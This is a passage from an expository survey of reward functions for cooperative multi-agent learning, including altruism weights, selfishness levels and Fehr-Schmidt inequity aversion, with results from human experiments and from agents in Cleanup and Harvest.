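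In groups of more than two, "other" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the sum of the other players' payoffs or their average. With six players and a = 1/2, the sum gives every player's payoff equal weight, while the average gives each other player's payoff a fifth of the weight of the agent's own.

### The selfishness level of a game

Apt and Schäfer use their formula to measure how much altruism a game requires. Its selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total payoff is also a Nash equilibrium. To calculate it, they start from the best outcome and consider every way in which one player could gain by changing its action. Each such change has an "appeal factor", which is the player's gain divided by the fall in the total. The selfishness level is the largest appeal factor. (If several outcomes tie for the highest total, the one that needs the least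 altruism counts.)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains one point and lowers the total from 6 to 5. The appeal factor is 1/1, so the selfishness level is 1, as in the last row of the table. Adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the selfishness level, but taking the logarithm of each payoff would.

The selfishness level reflects greed but not fear, because it requires only that one equilibrium be optimal. The Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of 0 because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium, yet more than a third of the selfish pairs trained by Tennant and colleagues ended up hunting hare. The harsher Prisoner's Dilemma has a level of 1/3, equivalent to a weight of 1/5, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium until the weight reaches 3/5.

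Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal but decided against it, because often no finite level of altruism is enough. For example, two players might get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can change anyone's payoff alone, so both choosing B remains an equilibrium however much they care about each other.

The effect of group size on the selfishness level depends on how cooperation produces benefits. In an n-player version of the running Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives up 1 and gives every other player 2. The selfishness level is then 1/(2(n − 1) − 1), which falls from 1 with two players to 1/7 with five and 1/197 with 100, because each added player also benefits. In a public-goods game, players instead contribute to a fund that multiplies contributions by k and divides the result equally. The level is (1 − k/n)/(k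 − 1), which for k = 2 rises from 1/2 with four players to 0.98 with 100, because the contributor gets a smaller share of the same total benefit.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) introduced a related measure, the self-interest level s. This is the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep, with the rest divided equally among the others, while still making cooperation worthwhile for everyone. For two players s equals 1 − a, so the Prisoner's Dilemma has a self-interest level of 2/3. In the n-player version it remains 2/3 for any group size. As the group grows, each other player's payoff needs less weight, but the total share given away stays at a third. In the public-goods game, players can keep only k/n, or 2% in a group of 100 with k = 2. The paper similarly finds that dilemmas that look alike can differ greatly, and that some large groups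 must share almost all their rewards.

Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including one model of the tragedy of the commons. Each player takes a fraction x of a shared resource and earns x(1 − t), where t is the total fraction taken. The players' total payoff is highest at t = 1/2. If two players take 0.25 each and one of them raises its share to 0.26, that player gains 0.0024 and the total payoff falls by only 0.0001, so the appeal factor is 24. The appeal factor grows without limit as the increase gets smaller, because the total payoff is almost flat near its maximum. So only a player who values everyone's payoff equally has no incentive to take more.

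This dilemma is less severe than its infinite selfishness level suggests. At α = 1, which corresponds to a weight of 1/3, two players in equilibrium take 4/7 of the resource between them and earn 98% of the best possible total, compared with 89% for two selfish players. The selfishness level measures how much altruism is needed to make the best outcome stable, but not how close a smaller weight would bring the players to it.

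### Estimating the weight in Cleanup and Harvest

No formula gives the required weight for a Markov game (one with many states and time steps) as complex as Cleanup, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated it by training agents in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They started with one agent and gradually added others until the game was full, training each agent only on its own reward. They then lowered s in steps to find the largest value at which the group's return was statistically no worse than the best they had measured. Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder to pass, because the agents have to abandon behaviour that already works for them.

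In Commons Harvest, a seven-agent version of Harvest, groups of up to four agents managed the apples well without sharing rewards, but groups of five or more ate them all and the apples stopped growing. When Willis and colleagues lowered s from 0.33 to 0.29, the mean collective return rose from 295 to 540, and no lower value gave a higher return. They therefore put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. At s = 0.29, an agent values another agent's apple 0.4 times as much as its own.

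Their estimate for Clean Up, also with seven agents, was between 0.25 and 0.29. At 0.25, another agent's apple counts half as much as one's own, the same rate that gave the highest return in the version of Clean Up that Guo and colleagues tested. The change was less sharp than in Commons Harvest. The return was 4,173 at s = 0.29 and 4,613 at s = 0.25, and the difference had a p-value of 0.06, below the cut-off of 0.1 that Willis and colleagues used. At the more common cut-off of 0.05, the estimate would have been between 0.29 and 0.33. These numbers are rough because each setting had only five training runs.

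Willis and colleagues then trained new groups from agents that knew the game but had never met another player. Agents trained at the estimated self-interest level did better in both games than agents trained on the team's reward, probably because they could more easily see the effects of their own actions. Groups trained at a slightly higher s also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. It may therefore take more altruism to make a selfish group cooperate than to teach cooperation to a new one.

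A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma. Five agents chose between red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, and others that reward the group. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does best in the long run by eating green ones, whose reward everyone shares. Agents trained from scratch did not learn this because the benefit arrives many steps later, and their low returns looked like selfishness. Putting a weight on others' payoffs does not fix this failure to learn, and sharing rewards slightly reduced the total reward.

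Willis and colleagues describe s as a contract under which agents exchange rewards. In Clean Up, one agent learned to clean full-time and ate no apples, but it received a share of every apple the others ate. If the weight is only a moral preference, the agent still cleans but its game payoff is zero. The formula has no term for the gap between players' payoffs, so at a = 1/3, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets the same reward of 3 from mutual cooperation as from exploiting its partner.

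### One prosocial learner in a Stag Hunt

The thresholds so far apply when every player has the same weight, but a designer often controls only one agent. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) shows that in one class of games a single altruistic agent can raise its own game payoff as well as its partner's, even though altruism may seem to invite exploitation.

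A generalised Stag Hunt is a game with R > T ≥ P > S. Suppose an agent believes that its partner will hunt with probability p. In the Stag Hunt with R = 5, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, an agent with weight a expects the following rewards:

- stag: 5p + (1 + 3a)(1 − p)
- hare: (4 − 3a)p + 2(1 − p)

Hunting stag is at least as good when

p ≥ (1 − 3a)/2

For a selfish agent, this gives the 50% calculated earlier. With a = 1/6, a probability of 25% is enough, and when a is 1/3 or more, the agent hunts whatever it believes. For any generalised Stag Hunt, the required probability is ((P − S) − a(T − S))/(R + P − S − T), which falls as a rises and reaches zero at the fear threshold.

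Suppose each player chooses the better action given its belief, and becomes more confident in its partner after seeing it hunt and less confident after seeing it stay away. If both players start above their required beliefs, they hunt, grow more confident and keep hunting. If both start below, they settle on hare. If only one starts above, the outcome depends on who adjusts faster. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting beliefs that lead to it. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the basin of joint hunting grows with either player's weight, and that once one player's weight is high enough, learning leads only to joint hunting, even if the partner is entirely selfish.

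If both starting beliefs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, two selfish players are certain to end up hunting stag in a quarter of cases and hare in another quarter. Giving one player a weight of 1/6 on the other's payoff raises the share for stag to three eighths and lowers the share for hare to one eighth. With a weight above 1/3, that player always hunts stag, and its selfish partner learns that joining it yields 5 instead of 4. The prosocial player then also receives 5, compared with 2 if both had hunted hare.

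Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this with agents that learn by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. In their matrix game, hunting together gave each agent 2 points, hunting hare always gave 1, and they varied the payoff from hunting alone, S. Making one agent prosocial, with a = 1/2, helped almost as much as making both prosocial. It did not guarantee success, which fits the theory, because T and P are equal in this game and only a weight of 1 would remove all fear. With S = −2, a weight of 1/2 lowers the required belief that the partner will hunt from 75% to 37.5%.

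In larger groups, the effect depended on who was connected to whom. Five agents each chose one action to play against all their neighbours. In a star network, where four agents interacted only with a fifth at the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt. In a fully connected group, one prosocial agent had little influence because each of the others also had three selfish neighbours.

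Altruism barely improved coordination in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort level from 0 to 5 and receive A times the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. The best outcome is for everyone to choose 5, but the groups coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiplier A was high. If everyone is at effort 2 and one player moves to 3, the lowest effort is still 2. That player loses a point and nobody gains, so no weight on others' payoffs can make the move worthwhile; it can only discourage players from lowering their effort.

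Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents on four games with many steps. Three took place on a 5-by-5 grid, and the fourth was a version of the video game Pong in which dropping the ball gives the other player a larger penalty the longer the rally has lasted. Prosocial rewards generally helped, but the benefit of having only one prosocial agent varied by game. In a two-player game called Harvest (not the orchard game described earlier), a plant gives one point to an agent that picks it young, but two points to both agents if either picks it ripe. Having one prosocial agent helped in Harvest because even random play often led to ripe plants, which let the selfish partner learn that waiting earned more points.

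Making one agent prosocial helped little in the grid version of the Stag Hunt. The stag chased the nearest agent, so early in training agents often met it alone and learned to avoid it. Even a prosocial agent will avoid the stag if its partner is never there to benefit. The theorem assumes that players know the payoffs, but these agents first had to come across joint hunting by chance.

The result also depends on the partner learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that an agent does better by being selfish if its partner won't adapt, and that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a true social dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with any weight above 1/3 is as vulnerable to a constant defector as a utilitarian agent.

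### Where altruism makes outcomes worse

Too much altruism can harm everyone in a game that selfish players handle well. Suppose two players can each take a prize or yield it. If one takes and the other yields, the taker gets 2. If both take, they get 1 each, and if both yield, neither gets anything.

| | Other yields | Other takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Take** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

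Selfish players both take and get 1 each, which is the highest possible total. A selfless player values only the other's payoff. If the other takes, yielding gives them 2 instead of 1, and if the other yields, they get nothing either way. Yielding is therefore never worse than taking and sometimes better. Two selfless learners that start with random play find that yielding earns an average reward of 1 and taking earns 0.5, so both learn to yield and end up with nothing. Once both yield, neither action earns any reward, so they have no reward signal that would teach them to take again.

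Players who maximise the total avoid this outcome. They prefer to take from a yielder, because the total rises from 0 to 2, and are indifferent between taking and yielding against a taker. With a weight a between 1/2 and 1, each player wants to do the opposite of the other. If they can't coordinate and so randomise, each takes with probability 2(1 − a) in equilibrium. At a = 0.9, both players yield at once 64% of the time.

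Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that an agent with a weight close to 1 may learn behaviour that lowers both its own payoff and the total. An agent with a weight of 1/2 or less gives up some of its own payoff only if the total rises, so their experiments used only weights of 0 and 1/2. This guarantee applies to each choice separately, however, and a group of such agents can still get stuck in a poor equilibrium.

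Economists and computer scientists measure this danger with the price of anarchy, the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Chen and colleagues calculated how it changes with altruism in several kinds of games, including ones where players split the cost of the facilities they use. Suppose two players each choose between a facility that costs 1 and another that costs 3. If both use the expensive one, they pay 1.5 each. A selfish player would switch to the cheap one and pay 1, leaving the other to pay the full 3 and raising the total from 3 to 4. The other would then switch too, and the total would fall to 1. A player with an altruism weight above 1/4 will not switch first, because doing so would raise its partner's cost. Two such players can therefore stay at the expensive facility indefinitely, paying three times as much as necessary.

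The Stag Hunt theorem requires T ≥ P, so it only covers games in which a lone cooperator never harms its partner. In this game, the lone cooperator is the first player to move to the cheap facility, and that move harms the partner. Altruism makes the move less attractive, which creates a bad equilibrium that selfish players did not have.

The next table gives the price of anarchy that Chen and colleagues report for four classes of games, restated in terms of a, the altruism weight on the sum of the other players' payoffs. In congestion games, players choose resources, such as roads, that slow down as more people use them. "Linear" means that the delay is a constant plus an amount proportional to the number of users. In valid utility games, players choose resources that together benefit society, with diminishing returns.

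| Class of game | a = 0 | a = 1/3 | a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing among n players | n | 2n | no limit |
| Linear congestion | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion, one resource each, same options for all | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

Worst-case equilibria therefore get worse with altruism in the first two classes, stay the same in the third and improve in the fourth. The improvement in the fourth class holds only if players do not randomise. If they do, the price of anarchy is at least 2 at every level of altruism. Chen and colleagues also studied the best equilibrium, and their upper limits on its cost fall as altruism rises. More altruism therefore makes good outcomes easier to sustain, although it can also make bad ones easier to sustain. For linear congestion games, the limit on the best equilibrium's cost falls from 2 times the lowest possible cost to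 1.33 times at a = 1/3 and to the lowest possible cost at a = 1/2.

Above an altruism weight of 1/2, the price of anarchy rises without limit in both kinds of congestion game. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) summarises results by Caragiannis and colleagues that use the same formula as the altruism weight a. When all players have the same options and use one resource each, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 for selfish players to 1 at a weight of 1/2, then rises, passing 4/3 again at 0.7. The paper also studies players who may care about some people more than others, but about nobody more than themselves. In linear congestion games, the price of anarchy for these players can reach 17/3, or about 5.7, compared with 3 for players who value everyone equally.

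These figures describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game in each class, which learning agents may rarely reach. In the two-facility example, a player who maximises the total should choose the cheap facility if it thinks the other player will do so with probability above 1/4, so learners that start with random play would find the good equilibrium. Chen and colleagues show that the upper limits for the first three classes also apply to the average result of players who learn over time, as long as no player could have done noticeably better by sticking to one fixed action. These limits are tight, because some game in each class has an equilibrium that reaches them. For cost sharing and linear congestion, the guarantee therefore weakens as altruism rises.

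Mixing altruists with selfish players can also leave a game with no stable outcome in which every player makes a fixed choice. Hoefer and Skopalik (2009), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, give an example with three selfish drivers, one pure altruist who minimises the total delay, and two identical roads. Each driver's delay is 4, 8, 9 or 11, depending on whether one, two, three or four drivers use the same road. With two drivers on each road, the total delay is 32. The altruist moves to the other road, because a three-to-one split lowers the total to 31. A selfish driver on the crowded road then switches to cut its own delay from 9 to 8, which restores the even split, and the altruist moves again. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that a stable outcome with fixed choices always exists if delays are linear, whatever mix of altruism the drivers have.

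## Inequity aversion: penalties for having less or more than others

An altruism weight works the same way whether the other player is richer or poorer than the agent. People are less even-handed. They often share when they are ahead and resent being behind. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, put both reactions into one utility function, which later became a reward for learning agents. For player i in a group of N, it is

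Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The envy coefficient α sets the penalty for having less than others, and the guilt coefficient β sets the penalty for having more. Economists call these two reactions disadvantageous and advantageous inequity aversion. Each sum runs over the other players, and dividing by N − 1 keeps the total weight of the comparisons the same in groups of any size. Players compare others only with themselves, so a gap between two other players doesn't matter to them.

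Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt (α ≥ β) and that β is at least 0 and below 1. At β = 1, a player would be willing to throw away a dollar just to shrink its lead by a dollar, which they consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up one point if doing so reduces the leading player's payoff by more than (1 + α)/α points. This threshold is two points at α = 1 and 1.25 at α = 4.

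With two players, the formula reduces to (1 − β)x + βy when the agent is ahead and (1 + α)x − αy when it is behind. Guilt (β) is therefore an altruism weight that applies only when the agent is ahead, and envy (α) is a negative altruism weight that applies only when it is behind.

### Guilt removes greed, but envy adds fear

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection leave no gap, so their values remain 3 and 2. Defecting on a cooperator is now worth 4 − 3β, and cooperating with a defector is worth 1 − 3α. In the effective game, therefore,

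greed = (T − R) − β(T − S) = 1 − 3β

fear = (P − S) + α(T − S) = 1 + 3α

Greed disappears when β reaches (T − R)/(T − S) = 1/3, the same threshold as for an altruism weight, and mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium. Fear remains, because envy makes being exploited worse than it was in the original game. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium at any level of envy or guilt, so once β reaches the threshold, the dilemma becomes a coordination problem like the Stag Hunt.

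A player with β above 1/3 should cooperate if it thinks the other player will cooperate with probability at least (1 + 3α)/(3α + 3β). The last column of the table gives this probability.

| Envy α | Guilt β | Defect on a cooperator | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperate with a defector | Belief needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | never enough |
| 0 | 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
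| 0 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 83% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 37% |

With these figures, cooperating with a partner who cooperates half the time earns more than defecting only if β exceeds α by at least 2/3. No player within Fehr and Schmidt's limits satisfies this condition, since Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy (α) is at least as strong as guilt (β). Two such learners that start with random play would probably drift into mutual defection, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

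Envy can also worsen outcomes in games that selfish players handle fairly well. In the Volunteer's Dilemma (T=5, R=4, S=2, P=1), a selfish player volunteers if the other won't. A player with envy α above 1/3 refuses even then, and if its guilt is also below 1/3, the effective game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, a player whose envy exceeds its guilt will hunt stag only if it is more than 50% confident that its partner will too.

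Fehr and Schmidt derive the coordination result from a more general public-goods game, and point out that both players need enough guilt. If only one does, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In larger groups, a few selfish members can have the same effect. In a group of five, two players with too little guilt always stop everyone from contributing, because the others would resent subsidising them.

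Letting the players move one after the other solves the problem. A second mover with β above 1/3 copies the first mover's choice, so even a selfish first mover does better by cooperating, earning 3 instead of 2. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who moved simultaneously.

### The evidence from human experiments

Fehr and Schmidt wanted a single model to explain why people behave fairly in some experiments and selfishly in others. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount. But in the studies they reviewed, 60 to 80% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and only 3% were below 20%. Responders often refused low offers, and the pattern persisted in an Indonesian experiment with stakes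 worth three months' income.

Envy explains why responders refuse low offers. Accepting a share s below one half is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and refusing is worth 0, so the responder refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a third of the money at α = 1 and four ninths at α = 4. Guilt explains some of the generous offers, since a proposer with β above 1/2 prefers an equal split even if the responder would accept less.

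Inequity-averse people can look entirely selfish in a market. In one experiment, nine proposers competed to make the best offer to a single responder. In all four countries tested, the responder was getting almost everything within about six rounds. Inequity aversion predicts this outcome whatever the players' coefficients, because no proposer can prevent an unequal result, so each might as well try to win.

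Public-goods experiments show a similar contrast. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, an average of 73% of participants contributed nothing in the final round. When participants in one of these experiments could pay to punish each other, about 80% contributed everything they had. Most of the punishment was by cooperators against defectors, as envy predicts.

In theory, one envious player can be enough to discipline a selfish group. If taking a point from someone costs the punisher c points, the threat to punish is credible when

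c < α / ((N − 1)(1 + α))

The enforcer also needs enough guilt to keep contributing. Nobody is punished in this equilibrium, because the selfish players expect to be punished if they don't contribute, and so they do.

The model fits some other experiments less well. In the dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other has no say, it predicts that dictators will give either half or nothing, but in one experiment about 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest fixing this with a curved guilt penalty. Intentions are harder to account for. In another experiment, responders accepted lower offers from a random device than from a person. In people, α therefore partly measures a reaction to being treated badly, and a reward computed from payoffs alone cannot distinguish a low offer made by a person from the same offer made at random.

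Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of the two coefficients from 40 articles. Mean envy was 0.467 and mean guilt was 0.331, just below the threshold of 1/3 in the running example. A player with these values would still have very little greed (0.007) and a lot of fear (2.4). But the coefficients vary widely between people, tasks and studies, as Nunnari stressed in an earlier version that put mean guilt at 0.290.

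### Inequality, waste or concern for the worst-off?

Those estimates depend on the formula being right, and some economists think it describes the wrong motive. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), pointed out that someone who refuses a low ultimatum offer both reduces inequality and retaliates, so the game can't separate the two motives. They designed 29 games to separate them and collected 1,697 decisions from 467 participants. About half the participants were willing to make a small sacrifice to raise the total payoff even when it increased inequality. Few gave up money to reduce inequality by lowering another person's payoff.

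Charness and Rabin's model puts a weight ρ on the other player's payoff when the decision-maker is ahead and a weight σ when it is behind. Fehr and Schmidt's formula is the special case ρ = β and σ = −α. Charness and Rabin found a large positive weight for people who were ahead, consistent with guilt, but a weight close to zero for people who were behind, unless the other person had treated them badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, fear under this model is 1 − 3σ. When σ is zero, fear stays at 1 instead of growing, so a reward based on these results would make cooperation easier to reach than a reward that includes envy. Charness and Rabin concede that these weights alone cannot explain why people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, so they add a term that reduces the weight on a player's payoff if that player misbehaves.

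Engelmann and Strobel's *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004) reports experiments in which participants could not retaliate. A participant chose how to pay three people, including themselves, and in most versions the choice did not affect their own payment. In one game, the participant received 8 German marks whatever they chose, and the other two received 16 and 5, 13 and 3, or 10 and 1. Fehr and Schmidt's formula favours the last option because it brings the richest person's payment closest to the participant's, even though both other people get less. Only 3% chose it, while 70% chose 16 and 5. When the most generous option meant accepting 7 marks instead of 9, 77% still chose it. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that most of their data reflected selfishness, a wish to raise the total (efficiency) and a wish to raise the lowest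 payoff (maximin).

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) replied in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that the participants had been students of economics and business, who learn in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. They repeated two of the games with other groups. In the game below, the person who decides is the poorest and gets 4 whichever row they choose, so maximin does not affect the choice. Efficiency favours the first row, and inequity aversion favours the last.

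| Payoffs (decider in the middle) | Total | Engelmann and Strobel's participants | Munich economics students | Munich students of other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4, 5 | 23 | 60% | 58% | 25% |
| 11, 4, 6 | 21 | 7% | 15% | 20% |
| 8, 4, 7 | 19 | 33% | 28% | 54% |

Bank employees and students in Zurich showed the same split between economists and others, and political views made no difference. Fehr and colleagues also objected to the statistical analysis because its measures of efficiency, self-interest, envy and guilt are mathematically dependent on one another. One must therefore be left out, and the choice changes which motives look important.

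The reply shows that many people will reduce others' total payoff to make payoffs more equal, but it does not support the exact formula. Fehr and colleagues did not repeat the game with 16 and 5 marks, and they accept that its results fit inequity aversion only if the penalties are not linear and envy need not exceed guilt. Whatever its relevance to human psychology, that game is a warning for designers of artificial agents, because an agent trained on the linear formula with α ≥ β > 0 would choose 10 and 1 over 16 and 5, which makes two others poorer and gains the agent no points.

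### From single payoffs to running totals

The formula compares final payoffs, but in games like Cleanup and Harvest the apples arrive one at a time. If agents compared rewards separately at each step, a player would be ahead for the moment in which it ate an apple and behind a moment later when someone else ate one. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each player a running total that fades over time, called a smoothed reward trace:

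eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is the player's game payoff at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. Each agent then learns from

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The guilt term in the published equation takes the difference between two traces that both belong to player j. This must be a mistake, because the term is meant to penalize the agent for being ahead of player j. The reward requires every agent to see every player's trace at every step.

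The traces also change what the coefficients mean. Suppose γλ is 0.95. An apple adds 1 to a player's trace when eaten, 0.95 a step later, and so on, for a total of 20 summed over all steps. For an agent ahead of everyone else, a guilt coefficient of 0.05 produces a total penalty of 0.05 × 20 = 1, which cancels the apple's value (ignoring discounting). A coefficient of 0.05 may therefore have a stronger effect with traces than the human average of 0.331 has in a one-shot game.

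A short calculation shows why guilt needs this kind of amplification. In the appendix, Hughes and colleagues consider a stretch of play too short for the harm from defecting to show. A defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d > c. If x of N players cooperate and N is large, a guilty defector's reward is

d − β(d − c)x/N

while cooperators, who are never ahead, still get c. Cooperation pays more only if βx/N is greater than 1, so β must be above 1, outside Fehr and Schmidt's range. Penalties that accumulate over many steps can reach that level with a much smaller coefficient.

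Envy lowers the cooperators' reward to

c − α(d − c)(1 − x/N)

and so discourages cooperation unless something else happens. Hughes and colleagues assume that envious cooperators fine the defectors, whose reward falls to d − α_D(d − c)(1 − x/N), where α_D is larger than α. Cooperation then pays when enough players are defecting. (The appendix swaps the letters, with α for guilt and β for envy. The formulas here keep α for envy.) This calculation assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors and does not explain how agents learn to aim them.

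Hughes and colleagues call inequity aversion an "early warning system". An agent that eats the last apples in an area does long-term damage, but the loss arrives so much later that a learner struggles to connect it to the action. Guilt penalises the agent immediately, while envy penalises those it has overtaken, which gives them a reason to fine it straight away.

### Guilty cleaners and envious police

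Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately in groups of five agents trained with A3C, a policy-gradient method with a critic. They got the best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, after trying a range of values.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned a high collective return without relying on fines, with two agents consistently cleaning large amounts of waste. An agent that eats while others clean can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. Guilt worked only when a large share of the group had it. Envy did not increase cooperation. An envious agent can fine a free-rider, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

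The results were reversed in Harvest, where envy helped much more than guilt. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. Whether an agent is ahead in Harvest depends on which apples happen to be nearby, so guilt is an unreliable signal of when to hold back. A single envious agent among five was enough to teach the others restraint, because it fined players who took too many apples.

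This matches Fehr and Schmidt's theory of the lone enforcer. An agent loses 1 point to fine another agent 50, so c, the ratio of the two, is 0.02. With five players, the threat to punish is credible at any α above about 0.09, and these agents had α = 5. In the theory, the threat alone is enough to sustain cooperation, but learning agents discover it only by being fined, and the envious agents fined the others a great deal. Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation as "grossly inefficient" because the fines wiped out much of the gain from the extra apples.

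The reward formula makes such waste attractive. Suppose an envious agent with α = 5 trails one player's trace by four points and is well ahead of the other three. It loses 5/4 × 4 = 5 points of reward at every step. If it fines that player, it loses 1 point but closes the gap immediately, so it benefits even though the group loses 51 points.

Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity penalties to check that their timing mattered. The delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest. This supports the idea that the penalties help agents link actions to distant consequences, in addition to changing which outcomes they prefer.

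Three small games showed guilt and envy separately. Two players sat in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, guilty agents pressed a button that sent their own uneaten apples to the other player, although this could only lower their game payoff. In another, one room started with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer player could destroy any apples the richer one had not yet collected. Envious agents did this even though it brought them no benefit. Selfish agents pressed neither button.

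Hughes and colleagues list several weaknesses of their method. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, so nearly everyone in the group must be guilty. The agents respond to rewards already received rather than to predictions, which can mislead them in games with a lot of chance. The designer must also decide how many agents should have each motive, which is especially hard when players' outcomes differ by design.

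### Replications and successors

Researchers now treat these experiments as an early step. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) calls guilt one of the first methods to make agents cooperate in Clean Up. It applies the same idea to reputation, so agents mainly dislike having a worse reputation than their peers. Inequity aversion is also still used as a baseline. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, it led the free-rider to leave more apples for its partner but did not increase cleaning much. The SocialJax experiments by Guo and colleagues tested individual and common rewards, a central critic and a reward for a preferred split, but not inequity aversion.

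In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues retested the inequity-averse agent of Hughes and colleagues, training it with PPO, and got considerably worse results. In Clean Up with five agents, a strong guilt penalty made the agents stop eating apples, and they harvested none in any trial run. The tuning procedure therefore selected a weak penalty. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the poor results to the reward traces, which make an agent that has just eaten look far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

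In Commons Harvest with seven agents, the mean collective return was −1,935, equivalent to about 38 fines per episode with no apples eaten. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. This suggests that envious policing is fragile, although it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the map, group size and learning algorithm were all different. Performance also fell as groups grew, which Mohamed and colleagues attribute to each agent having more players it can fall behind.

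One form of inequity aversion compares players' expected future rewards as well as their past ones. Each agent estimates the others' rewards with its own model, then adds the future reward it would expect to earn in each player's position. An agent that has been cleaning next to a recovering orchard then no longer counts as poor, because it can expect to eat apples later. In Clean Up, each of the five agents did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, for an average return of 270. Their total was about 12% below the 1,530 apples of the most productive group in the experiments, whose agents valued the others' true rewards with no concern for equality. But the poorest agent in that group got nothing, and two agents did 96% of the cleaning.

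The inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead had seen the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window, as in the original experiments, these agents stopped cooperating. Removing the look-ahead restored some cooperation. The agents still estimated past rewards accurately, but with only a partial view they misjudged the others' prospects and reacted to reward gaps that did not exist.

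A third game, Escape Room, shows that an inequity-averse reward does not guarantee an equal outcome. Three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Selfish agents never pulled it. Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead reached the best possible total of 17, but the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. The traces restart with each episode, so the formula does not account for who pulled the lever in earlier ones.

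Fehr and Schmidt predicted that cooperation would be harder to sustain in asymmetric games, such as those where players value the same things differently, because the efficient outcome is then no longer the equal one. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tested this in a version of Harvest where apples are worth more to some agents than to others. Its modified "Fair&Local" penalties produced higher returns and preserved the apples better than the standard penalties. Mohamed and colleagues doubled the value of apples for two of five agents in Clean Up. With every reward they tested, including inequity aversion based on the agents' true payoffs, those two agents ate about as many apples as the others and so ended up with about twice the return.

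## Rewards based on the ratio between payoffs

Inequity aversion measures the gap in points, so it treats payoffs of 104 and 101 as just as unequal as payoffs of 4 and 1. As proportions, the first split is almost equal and the second is very unequal. Two reward functions for learning agents use proportions. One scores how close two payoffs are to equal, and the other compares the actual split with one the designer chose.

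### The poorer player's share

The egalitarian agent of Tennant and colleagues learns from payoff-ratio equality, which also serves as their measure of equality:

1 − |x − y| / (x + y)

If y is the smaller payoff, this simplifies to 2y/(x + y), which is twice the poorer player's share of the total. With payoffs of 4 and 1, the poorer player has a fifth of the total and the score is 0.4. With payoffs of 104 and 101, the score is 0.985.

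Tennant and colleagues call the score a two-agent variation of the Gini coefficient. It is 1 minus twice the standard coefficient, which cannot exceed 1/2 for two payoffs. Statisticians often correct the coefficient for small groups in the same way, multiplying it by N/(N − 1), which is 2 for two players.

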